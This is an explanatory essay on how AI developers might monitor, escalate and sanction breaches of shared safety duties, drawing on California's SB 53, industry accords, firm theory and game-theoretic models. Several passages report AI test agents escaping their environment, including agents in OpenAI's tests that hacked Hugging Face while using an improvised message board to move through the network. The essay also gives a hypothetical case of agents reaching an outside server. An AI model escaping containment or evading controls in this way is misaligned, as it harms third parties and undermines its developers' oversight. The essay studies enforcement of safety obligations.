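# How AI developers can enforce shared safety obligations on one another: monitoring, escalation and graduated sanctions

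## Shared safety duties among AI developers, and the problem of enforcing them

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that there are only a handful of them because few firms have the computing power, expertise and money. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are often named, and the group also includes Microsoft, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI.

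AI developers compete hard, but they increasingly owe the same safety duties: to test models for dangerous abilities, to publish how they manage risk, and to report when a model does something dangerous. A safety duty that several developers have at once is a shared safety obligation. These obligations are a problem to enforce because developers have no authority relation with one another, like the one that lets an employer instruct an employee and discipline one who refuses. If OpenAI falls short, Anthropic can't order it to comply, and neither can Meta. Developers instead have peer enforcement, in which firms of equal standing monitor and penalize one another without a superior.

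Developers take on shared duties through laws, contracts or public pledges. The best-known American law is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

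The nearest example of a contract is an agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, signed in March 2025. They agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats against them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Joining was voluntary, but a firm that receives such information may use it only for listed safety purposes, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the pilot.

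On September 29, 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a White House accord promising internal controls, independent audits and oversight by a board committee. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that the accord created no new legal requirements and that President Trump called it morally binding.

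Membership differs between arrangements. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in both the pilot and the accord, while xAI signed only the accord. Anyone judging whether a firm broke a rule therefore has to check first that the firm had accepted it.

### Why a firm may gain by cutting corners alone

Suppose every developer agrees to test each new model for an extra six months before release. If all of them do it, none falls behind, and all benefit from a lower risk of disaster and from calmer customers and lawmakers. But if one firm secretly skips the extra testing, it releases six months before its rivals and wins their customers, while still enjoying most of the safety that their testing provides. The rivals have the same incentive to cheat, even if they expect others to cheat, because waiting would then only lose them time. All of them may end up skipping the tests, although each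 would prefer that everyone ran them.

A firm that benefits from others' compliance without complying itself is a free rider. *Who will put on the brakes first?*, an opinion piece in Financial Express, applies the problem to real firms, suggesting that OpenAI could lose its technological lead if it held back its next model for six months while Anthropic or Google carried on at full speed.

A developer may still test thoroughly, whatever its rivals do, because it fears that an accident of its own would ruin it. Developers have also shown some restraint on their own. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, reported that Anthropic recently delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. That is much less than the industry's leaders say they want. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Musk all said that AI development needs to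 slow down. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, observed that each of the leading developers could in theory have slowed its own work at any time, but competition discouraged this, so their proposals depended on mutual collaboration and to some extent on government.

By the end of November Amodei had concluded that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Congress has passed no such law. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow and start-ups cannot. Peer enforcement raises the same suspicion, because a firm that accuses a competitor of a safety breach may be trying to protect the public or to slow the competitor down.

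Incident disclosure means telling other firms, an authority or the public about a harmful or dangerous event involving an AI system. Firms are tempted to avoid it more because it exposes them than because it delays their work. A firm that reports an incident gives its rivals a useful warning and gets nothing back for that particular report, while a firm that keeps quiet still receives everyone else's warnings. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing loses its value quickly once participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. Failure to report is also harder to detect than an early model release, which anyone can see, because an unreported incident looks the same to outsiders as no incident.

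Firms still have one strong reason to care about each other's conduct, because outsiders tend to judge the industry as a whole. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed. Six weeks later, three state lawmakers responded by demanding that all the leading developers jointly negotiate an industry-wide pact on the pace of development, with third parties verifying compliance, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

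Anthropic and Meta had by then disclosed breakouts of their own, so this is not purely a case of one firm's accident affecting how the others are seen. Still, OpenAI itself has appealed to the position it shares with other labs. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reported that when the state sued in November, OpenAI's spokesman complained that the suit singled out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

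When AI developers share a reputation, each has a motive to hold the others to their safety duties, but also a motive to keep quiet about what it finds. Exposing a rival's accident may contribute to a scandal that damages the developer's own reputation too.

### An invented example: developers A, B, C and D

In a hypothetical case, four frontier developers, A, B, C and D, have agreed to tell each other about serious incidents within 72 hours. The deadline is realistic, since New York's frontier AI law sets the same one, according to CSIS, and regulators sometimes use it for data breaches. The developers' agreement does not define "serious".

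B is testing agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents leave their test environment and reach an outside server. B sends no notice. After the 72 hours, A hears of the episode from a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests models or inspects safety practices. A asks B for an explanation, and B replies that the agents harmed nothing and that it owed nobody a notice. C and D have not heard about the episode.

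Who may look into what happened? Who decides whether B broke the agreement? And what may follow if it did?

### Four tasks inside "enforcement"

On the day of the White House accord, Trump told reporters that the signatories were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Policing in that sense covers at least four jobs, and an arrangement can provide for one without the others.

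Somebody has to set the standard, and A, B, C and D only partly did so when they signed. The meaning of "72 hours" is clear, but nobody has settled what counts as "serious".

Monitoring means finding out whether a member of an agreement is doing what it promised. A learned of the escape by luck. The records that would show what the agents did are on B's computers, probably alongside details of unreleased models that B has good reason to keep from a competitor. The evaluator may be unable to share more because it owes B confidentiality. B can give an honest commercial reason for refusing to open its records, but it would give the same reason if it had something to hide.

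Establishing the facts would not always settle a dispute, because A and B might agree on what the agents did and still disagree about whether B owed a notice. At present B decides that question itself. If A decided it, or if A, C and D voted on it, B would be judged by its competitors. The four could instead provide for escalation, which means moving an unresolved dispute to a higher decision-maker or a stronger measure. They might name an arbitrator in advance, or set up a self-regulatory body, an organisation that an industry funds to make rules for its members and perhaps to discipline them. B would have to consent to any of these arrangements, and it would be easier to get that consent before the incident than after.

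Last, somebody may impose a sanction, a penalty for breaking an obligation. Graduated sanctions start small and grow with the seriousness or repetition of the breach. For B, they might range from a private warning to a report to C and D, a public statement, and finally suspension from the agreement. Suspension can undermine the agreement's purpose of preventing dangerous tests, because B's next test becomes more dangerous if A, C and D stop sending it their warnings. Suspension also carries a legal risk, because competitors that agree to refuse to deal with a particular firm form a group boycott, which competition law may forbid.

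The White House accord seems to cover these four jobs unevenly. It gives the signatories a standard and a promise of outside audits. But it has no penalties or enforcement mechanism, and it leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) noted.

California divided the work differently. Developers design their own risk practices and public bodies check their claims, an approach that the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes as trusting and then verifying. For incidents, though, the legislature set the reporting duty itself. The Office of Emergency Services reviews the reports, and the attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A competitor cannot sue over a breach, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial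 Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). If B had broken that law, A's role in enforcing it would be limited to telling the state what it knew.

### Bad faith, mistake and honest disagreement

All A can observe is that no notice came. At least three different stories would explain it.

B may have breached in bad faith, if its managers concluded that the escape was serious but hid it to protect a product launch. Or B may have meant to comply, but an engineer logged the escape as a network fault and the deadline had passed by the time anyone understood what had happened. Short deadlines make this more likely. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that deadlines which assume the firm has already worked out the cause will lead to premature and unreliable reports or put an unrealistic burden on whoever must file them. Finally, B may have known exactly what had happened but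 sincerely believed that it owed no notice, because it read "serious" to mean "causing damage".

That last reading is more plausible than it may sound to A. Most of the incidents that developers must report under California's law involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, which counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A harmless escape like B's would probably not qualify. State officials took the same view of the far more serious Hugging Face hack. One told a legislative hearing that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

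Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to cases in which a model's behaviour "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's secrets. Under that wording a possibility of harm is enough, so B's answer that nothing was damaged would no longer settle whether the escape was reportable. That would depend on what was on the server and how the agents got in. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers uses another category, the "serious cybersecurity breach", with a five-day deadline. The same escape could therefore be reportable in one place and not in another, even if everyone involved was honest.

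More precise definitions would help. The Frontier Model Forum argues that when definitions are vague, each organisation interprets them in its own way and the reports stop being comparable. The Forum's members would have to file those reports, so its preference for narrow definitions also serves their interests. California's definition was fairly precise, but it did not cover the Hugging Face hack.

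The right response depends on which explanation is true. If B acted in bad faith, the sanction should outweigh what B gained by staying silent. If B made a mistake, it mainly needs better procedures, and perhaps a penalty if the mistake keeps happening. If B honestly disagreed about what "serious" means, the four firms need a ruling on the word so that they all know what to report next time. Punishing B for a reasonable reading of a vague word might teach the others to send notices about trivial problems or to avoid working closely with evaluators.

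California's law forbids AI developers from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that they made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption covers only statements, so it would not excuse a developer for failing to file an incident report.

A cannot easily tell these explanations apart, and if B acted in bad faith, it will claim an honest disagreement. Accepting that claim too readily invites more concealment, but doubting it too much risks a false alarm, meaning a finding of breach against a firm that complied. B may then retaliate or leave the agreement.

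Direct evidence on how AI developers handle such disputes is thin, since the three arrangements described at the start date from 2025 and 2026. The economic theory of the firm explains what an employer has that A lacks. Game theory gives the conditions under which A's threats would keep B to its word if both calculate well, and laboratory experiments test how people behave when they can punish their equals, though usually for small stakes. Field studies and the histories of other industries show enforcement working or failing over years, but in settings that differ from AI in important ways. The legal texts establish what B has promised and what A may lawfully do about it. The developers' own conduct since the summer of 2026 is the most direct evidence, though the record is short.

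## How enforcement between firms differs from an employer's authority over employees

If B's engineers worked for A, A could order them to hand over the records of the escape the same day. Economists have argued since the 1930s about where an employer gets this power, and some deny that it exists. AI developers have no common employer, so these answers help identify what they would have to create by agreement.

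### What an employer's authority consists of

Coase (1937) argued in *The Nature of the Firm* that a workman moves from one department of a company to another because somebody orders him to. He was objecting to the economic theory of the 1930s, which held that prices direct workers and materials to wherever they are worth most.

Coase argued that firms exist because using a market costs money. People have to find out prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. Employment replaces many of those contracts with one, in which a worker agrees, for pay, to obey an employer "within certain limits". The contract sets the limits, and the employer fills in the details later. This suits long relationships, in which the buyer of a service can't know in advance exactly what it will want. Coase found the same idea in the law of his day, which distinguished servants, whose master had the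 right to control how they worked, from independent contractors, who owed only the result.

The agreement among developers A, B, C and D has the kind of gap Coase described, because nobody could list every serious incident in advance. An employer closes such a gap by telling staff what to report, but none of the four developers has the right to give the others such instructions.

*A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (Simon, 1951) presents a mathematical model of the choice between a sales contract and an employment contract. In a sales contract, the worker promises a specific task at a set price. In an employment contract, the worker accepts a wage and lets the employer pick the task later from an agreed range. The employer gains the value of the task minus the wage, and the worker gains the wage minus the burden of the task.

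Suppose an office can either hire a clerk only to file documents or keep the right to choose on the day between filing and answering the telephone. One job will be worth $100 to the office and the other $40, with even odds, and nobody knows in advance which. The least the clerk would accept is $20 for filing and $25 for answering the telephone. A contract for filing alone brings the office $70 on average, which leaves $50 for the two sides to share after subtracting the clerk's $20 minimum. If the office can choose on the day, it always gets the $100 job, the clerk's minimum averages $22.50, and the two sides share $77.50. But if the clerk hates the telephone so much that the minimum for answering it is $90, the average minimum rises to $55 and the two sides share only $45, so they do better to agree on filing alone.

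Authority is therefore worthwhile when the person giving orders is unsure what will be needed and the person obeying doesn't much mind which order they get. AI developers meet the first condition, since none of them knows what precautions next year's models will require, but they rarely meet the second. An order to delay a release could cost B a great deal of money, and A might profit from giving it. B might let others decide the format of an incident report, but it has good reason not to let them set its release dates.

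In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz rejected the idea that employers have a special power over employees. They argued that an employer can only stop dealing with a worker or go to court, and that a shopper can do the same to a grocer. In their view, firms exist because it is hard to judge each person's contribution to teamwork. When two people lift a heavy load together, you can't tell from the result which of them slacked. The team therefore gains if someone specialises in watching. The watcher has a reason to do it well if he can change who is on the team and keeps the profit left after paying everyone else.

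If Alchian and Demsetz are right, A's position is closer to an employer's than it first appears, but A still lacks most of what the employer they describe has. The incident agreement involves no purchases, so A has little business to withdraw from B, and nobody earns a profit from monitoring B accurately. Competing with B gives A a reason to watch it closely but not to judge it fairly.

Scott Masten replied in *A Legal Basis for the Firm* (1988) that the law does treat employees and grocers differently. Even if the contract doesn't mention them, an employee has duties to obey reasonable orders, be loyal to the employer's interests, and disclose information that matters to the employer's business. An independent contractor broadly owes what the contract says. If an engineer hid an escape log from her employer, she would therefore breach her duty even if no company rule mentioned logs, but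 B could keep the same log from A without breaching any duty, unless it had promised to share it.

Masten's reply is more convincing about information than about punishment. Employers seldom sue workers for disobedience and mostly dismiss them instead, which is the remedy Alchian and Demsetz had in mind. But developer A most needs developer B to have a duty to disclose information, and ordinary dealings between companies don't create one.

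Courts also treat the two relationships differently. Williamson (2002), in *The Theory of the Firm as Governance Structure*, noted that courts refuse to hear disputes between parts of the same company over matters such as internal prices, delays or poor quality, unless someone shows fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest. The firm becomes "its own court of ultimate appeal", so its managers can settle these disputes by decree. Two separate companies with the same dispute over a contract can sue each other. Williamson's point applies less well to staff, since courts do hear employees who claim that an employer dismissed them for an unlawful reason.

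Many business relationships, such as franchises and long-term supply contracts, lie between a market purchase and a single company. Williamson argued in 1991 that these hybrids, like markets and hierarchies, have their own type of contract law. In Richter's (2008) summary, courts work best for markets, stay out of most conflicts inside hierarchies, and in hybrids largely give way to arrangements that the parties design themselves. Williamson's examples include penalties for leaving early, ways to verify information, and specialised procedures for settling disputes.

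An agreement among AI developers resembles a hybrid, but the developers depend less on one another. Williamson expected companies to build these protections when each had made investments that would lose value if the other left, as when a supplier buys a machine that makes parts for one customer. If the incident agreement collapsed, B would lose A's warnings but could still build and sell models as before. When the shared obligation is only a pledge, like the White House accord, A has no boss to appeal to and no contract to enforce in court.

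### Discipline by steps at work

Many employers punish misconduct through progressive discipline, in which the penalty rises if the behaviour continues. An AI company might, for example, impose increasing penalties on an engineer who repeatedly starts tests without switching on the monitoring software.

When an employee first breaks a rule, her supervisor talks to her, explains the rule and keeps a note of the conversation. If she breaks it again, a manager or the personnel department investigates by reading the system logs, interviewing colleagues and asking for her side of the story. A written warning then records what she did, what must change and what will happen next time. Such warnings often lapse after six or twelve months.

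A third breach may bring suspension without pay. Employers also suspend people to keep them away from the workplace during an investigation, usually on full pay because the employer hasn't yet decided whether they did anything wrong. The last step is dismissal, though an employer can go straight to it for gross misconduct such as sabotage or theft.

An employer investigates, judges and punishes its own employees, so different people within the company should do those jobs. Acas, the British public body that publishes a code of practice on workplace discipline, advises that where practicable one person should investigate misconduct and another should run the hearing. The employee may then appeal, preferably to a manager who had no part in the case. In California, an employer may not rely on AI alone for a disciplinary decision, according to Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from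 relying on AI to fire workers*.

An employee's chance of an outside hearing depends on where she works. In Britain, an employee who qualifies for protection can challenge an unfair dismissal at an employment tribunal. In an American workplace with a union, the union can usually bring the case to an independent arbitrator, who asks whether she knew the rule, whether the investigation was fair and whether the penalty fitted the offence. The arbitrator can order the company to take her back. Most other American employees work "at will", so the employer may skip all the steps and dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid.

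Firms can copy a good deal of this procedure, including the early private warning, the separation of investigator from judge, and the appeal. They can't copy the powers behind it so easily:

| | Employer and employee | Developer and competing developer |
|---|---|---|
| Power to order | A manager may give any reasonable instruction within the job | None, beyond what the other firm promised by contract |
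| Access to information | The employer owns the records, and the employee must answer questions about the work | The other firm may refuse, unless it agreed to inspection |
| First warning | A supervisor talks to the employee | One safety team contacts the other privately |
| Written warning | The employer records the breach and sets a deadline for improvement | A formal notice alleges a breach and asks for a remedy |
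| Interim measures | The employer suspends the employee and cuts off computer access the same day | A firm holds back its own information, or asks an arbitrator or court for an urgent order if a contract allows it |
| Final sanction | Dismissal | Expulsion from the agreement |
| Appeal | A senior manager, and in some cases an arbitrator, tribunal or court | Whatever the agreement provides |
| Exit | The employee may resign, but loses the wage | The firm may withdraw, and keeps its models, staff and customers |
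| Who bears the cost of punishing | The employer, which also gains from better discipline | The firm that acts, while every firm shares the gain |

Interim measures and the final sanction matter most for safety. An employer who suspends or dismisses the careless engineer stops her from running another unmonitored test. If A, C and D expel B, the expulsion may hurt B, but B can still run the same test the next day with the same computers.

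The last row helps to explain why a firm may not act on another firm's breach. A company pays its managers to deal with misconduct and benefits when they do. If A confronts B, A alone pays the lawyers and risks retaliation, but C and D also benefit from any improvement in B's behaviour.

### What companies use instead of a boss

Commercial contracts often contain a tiered dispute clause, which sends a disagreement through increasingly formal steps. In a version for the four developers, A would send B a written notice, and their heads of safety would have ten days to settle the matter. If they failed, the chief executives would have another ten days. The companies would then try mediation, in which a neutral person helps the two sides reach a settlement but can't impose one. If that failed too, somebody outside both companies would make a binding decision.

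That person could be an arbitrator, a private judge whom the parties choose. Courts in most countries enforce arbitrators' awards under a 1958 treaty, the New York Convention, and seldom reconsider the merits of the decision. The parties can also agree in their contract to send narrow technical questions to an expert, who investigates and decides without a full hearing. In B's case, an expert could determine whether the agents left the test environment and what they reached, while an arbitrator would be better suited to rule on what the four firms meant by "serious".

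A neutral expert would also ease the confidentiality problem, because B could show its logs to the expert without showing them to A. Some 2026 proposals go further and would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

Tiered clauses are slower than a manager's instruction. The steps above take weeks, but the incident agreement allows 72 hours for a notice. Some arbitration rules let a party ask for an emergency arbitrator, who can issue a temporary order within days. The clause must also be clear enough to apply.

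Companies that have such clauses may still prefer not to use them. Stewart Macaulay interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms for *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963), his study of how Wisconsin businesses used contract law. Companies often planned their exchanges loosely, and when something went wrong they usually settled it by telephone without mentioning the contract or threatening to sue. They wanted to keep the other side's business and protect their own reputation. Insisting on the exact terms of a contract suggested distrust, and lawsuits cost money. Businessmen were more willing to turn to the law when a relationship was already ending, as when a manufacturer dropped a dealer.

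That pattern would favour a private call from A to B as the first step, which is also how workplace discipline starts. But most of Macaulay's companies traded with each other. A supplier that let a customer down could expect to lose orders, whereas A buys nothing from B under the incident agreement. Buyers also noticed when goods arrived late or broken, but a missing incident notice is easy to overlook.

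Other traders have built something closer to their own court. *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (Bernstein, 2001) describes how American cotton merchants and mills opted out of the public courts almost entirely. They took their disputes to arbitrators from the trade, who applied detailed written rules and gave reasons for their decisions. A trader who refused to obey an award faced expulsion from the trade association, which told the other members about the refusal. Because merchants depended on doing business with those members, this news could ruin them, so traders mostly complied.

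Cotton arbitrators had an easier job than an AI arbitrator would have. They could examine a sample of the cotton, look up the market price and calculate what one side owed the other. Nobody can yet put a comparable figure on a failure to warn others about an escaped agent. Expulsion also hurts a cotton merchant more than it would hurt an AI developer, whose customers are mostly outside the group. Written, reasoned decisions transfer best to AI, and they would guide C and D as well as B.

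Many promises between companies are too vague for any arbitrator. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy studied these in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (2002). A relational contract is an informal agreement that lasts because both sides value their future dealings. In its simplest form, a party keeps its word if

gain from breaking the promise today ≤ (yearly value of continuing − yearly value after a breakdown) ÷ interest rate.

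Suppose B would gain $10 million by hiding the escape, and exchanging warnings with the other firms is worth $2 million a year to B. At an interest rate of 10%, the future exchange is worth $20 million, so B reports the escape. If B discounts the future at 25% a year, perhaps because it expects the industry to look completely different soon, the exchange is worth only $8 million, so B hides the escape. This calculation assumes that the other firms will find out if B hides it.

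Baker, Gibbons and Murphy applied the same test inside companies. A boss who promises a bonus for work whose quality no court could measure may be tempted not to pay it. Bringing two parties into one firm changes who owns what, and therefore who is tempted to break a promise, but the parties still have to trust each other. A company's promise not to punish staff for raising safety concerns depends on trust in the same way.

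### When the warning comes from below

An employee who sees a danger can report it to a manager, then to the manager's superior, and perhaps to the board. This escalation works only if somebody higher up is willing to act.

Two OpenAI employees wrote to top executives months before the company's models hacked Hugging Face, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). They worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said no additional security measures followed. OpenAI's spokesman told the newspaper that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

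Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a second warning came on June 27, when a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. The staff who responded traced the activity to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network. Those on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

Neither episode proves that a different answer would have prevented the hack, and the account of the emails comes partly from unnamed employees. But OpenAI had every power that an employer has. It owned the records, could give orders to everyone involved and could have halted the tests at once. These powers don't help when the people who hold them would rather not act, and OpenAI's executives were under pressure to release on time, the same pressure that tempts a developer to break an agreement with its rivals.

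Peer enforcement has an advantage here because OpenAI's executives could end an internal debate about the release schedule by making the decision themselves, but they couldn't have stopped a rival from raising the alarm. However, the rival would first have had to know about the problem, and OpenAI's own employees were best placed to tell the rival about it.

An employee who takes such a warning outside the company risks a great deal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, put nearly $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality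 agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and the risks that worried these employees weren't illegal.

California's SB 53, which also sets the state's incident-reporting duty, partly closes that gap. It protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. They may report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

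The whistleblower protection in California's AI law covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovered such a risk would have to rely on ordinary whistleblower law. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) blamed late amendments to the bill for narrowing eligibility and weakening the safeguards that critics had wanted.

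A bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover more people. Under it, current and former employees and independent contractors could report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

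SB 53's list of protected recipients doesn't include competing developers or third-party evaluators. This matters for peer enforcement because a developer can use its authority over staff to cut off information its rivals need. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and violated its policies. It didn't identify the organisation or the information, so outsiders can't judge whether the researchers were passing on a warning, leaking trade secrets or doing both. In any case, employees elsewhere may conclude that talking to an evaluator is dangerous.

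Employees do have some power over their employer. The economists Baudry and Tinel point out that employees with specialised skills can shift the balance of power, and that an employer's authority depends on employees accepting it. AI researchers are hard to replace. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies is a real job now*, argues that AI companies respond to criticism partly because they fear that their staff will conclude they are "the bad guys" and leave. But resignation is a crude way to enforce a safety duty because, although it may embarrass the company, it also removes someone who was willing to object.

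### Developer B, with and without a boss

If B were a department of A instead of a rival, A's head of safety could stop the tests the evening she heard of the escape, collect the logs and question the engineers. She could rule that "serious" would from then on include any escape, harmful or not. An engineer who had mistaken the escape for a network fault might get a verbal warning and some training, and one who had hidden it might lose his job. With a product launch approaching, she could also decide that the escape wasn't worth pursuing. The matter would then probably end, and C and D would never hear of it.

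Although the four firms have no common boss, their agreement could have given an expert access to the logs within days, let an arbitrator rule on disputed wording, and barred members from punishing employees for answering the expert's questions. These terms would not let firm A stop firm B's next test. Only B's managers can do that, so the agreement would also have to require them to pause similar tests while the expert investigates.

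## Theory: when the threat of sanctions keeps equals to an agreement

Only B's managers can stop B's next test, so A, C and D have to make stopping the better choice for B. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's formula for informal agreements assumes that the others will find out about a breach. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can also model cases where they might not.

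### What a threat has to be worth

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each decide every round whether to comply with a shared safety obligation or cheat. If both comply, each earns 3. If both cheat, each earns 1. If only one cheats, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. In a single round, each developer earns more by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and earn 1. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

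The calculation changes when the game repeats with no fixed end. Let δ be the weight a firm puts on the next round, so that at δ = 0.9 a dollar next round counts as 90 cents now. The weight falls if interest rates rise or the firm doubts that there will be a next round. Suppose A complies until it catches B cheating and then never cooperates again, a strategy known as the grim trigger. A catches each breach with probability p and can't infer one from its own earnings.

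By cheating once, B gains 5 − 3 = 2. If A catches it, B earns 1 instead of 3 in every later round. Those losses of 2, each weighted by how far away it is, add up to 2δ/(1 − δ). Complying therefore pays if

2 ≤ p × 2δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/(1 + p).

If A catches every breach, B complies if the weight is at least 0.5. If A catches one breach in four, the weight must be at least 0.8. These thresholds are the same if B plans to cheat every round until A catches it. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a study of people playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an AI, gives the general rule for perfect detection. The minimum weight is the difference between the payoffs for cheating alone and mutual compliance, divided by the difference between the payoffs for cheating alone and mutual cheating. Here that is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

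If a firm faces 10% interest and each round lasts a year, δ is about 0.91. If the firm also expects a one-in-five chance each year that a technical leap will make the agreement irrelevant, δ drops to about 0.73. It would then comply if A caught half of all breaches, but not if A caught a quarter. The earlier example of the hidden escape works the same way. B would gain $10 million by hiding the escape but risk losing future warnings worth $20 million, so B reports it only if the others have at least an even chance of finding out.

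Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each firm expects the other to cheat every round, cheating is still its best reply, however much it cares about the future. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) notes that in experiments on repeated games, the condition is necessary but not sufficient for high cooperation, because people also act on their beliefs about the other player. A public accord without penalties may therefore still help if it persuades each signatory that the others intend to comply.

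### False alarms and the size of the fine

A may also punish a firm that kept its word. Suppose that cheating gains a firm g, that the members fine a cheat with probability p, and that they mistakenly fine an honest firm with probability q. With a fine of F, a cheat expects to pay pF and an honest firm expects to pay qF. Only the difference between the two discourages cheating, so the fine works if

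g ≤ (p − q)F, or F ≥ g/(p − q).

With g = 2, p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the fine must be at least 2/0.4 = 5. An honest member pays this fine one round in ten, an average of 0.5 a round. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of accuracy, always with a gain of 2 from cheating.

| Chance of fining a cheat | Chance of fining an honest firm | Smallest fine that deters | Honest firm's average cost per round | What remains of its 3 |
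|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 4.2 | 0.08 | 2.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 0.1 | 40 | 4 | −1 |

Without an agreement, each firm earns 1. If the members fine 20% of cheats and 10% of honest firms, an honest firm gains nothing by joining. If they fine only 15% of cheats, it would be worse off joining.

Gary Becker made a well-known case for high fines in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). Detection costs money and fines cost little to collect, so a government can save on police by fining more heavily. Some formal models support this trade-off. *Punishment and inspection for governing the commons in a feedback-evolving game* models people who share a natural resource. In that model, the joint effect of inspection and punishment depends on their product, so doubling the penalty makes up for halving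 the inspections.

That trade-off between detection and fines holds only if nobody punishes the innocent. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1, halving detection from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the necessary fine from 5 to 13.3, and the honest firm's average cost rises from 0.5 to 1.33. Better detection lowers both figures. Raising the fine above the necessary level doesn't improve compliance by a firm that reasons this way, but it makes membership more expensive for honest firms. A government can impose that extra cost because people can't opt out of its laws, but B can decline to sign the agreement.

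The members could divide the fines equally among themselves, which would return much of what honest firms paid. But each firm would profit from every finding against another, and as competitors they already have reasons to accuse one another.

### Punishing on a poor signal

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Edward Green and Robert Porter, 1984) examines a cartel of firms that agree to keep output low so that prices stay high. Each firm sees the market price but not the others' output. The price falls if a firm secretly produces more, but also if customers buy less. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they all compete freely for a fixed number of rounds and then go back to the cartel.

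In this model no firm cheats, but price wars still break out whenever demand is weak. The firms can work out that nobody cheated, but they have to punish low prices anyway, because otherwise each firm would have an incentive to cheat.

Ending the punishment after a while limits the damage from false alarms. Suppose δ is 0.9 and an alarm goes off with probability 0.5 after a breach and 0.1 without one. An alarm suspends cooperation, and each developer then earns 1 a round. With future rounds discounted by δ, an agreement with no false alarms would be worth 30 to each developer, and having no agreement is worth 10. If the first alarm ends cooperation for good, the agreement is worth only about 20.5. A suspension of five rounds, the shortest that still deters cheating, leaves it worth about 24.6.

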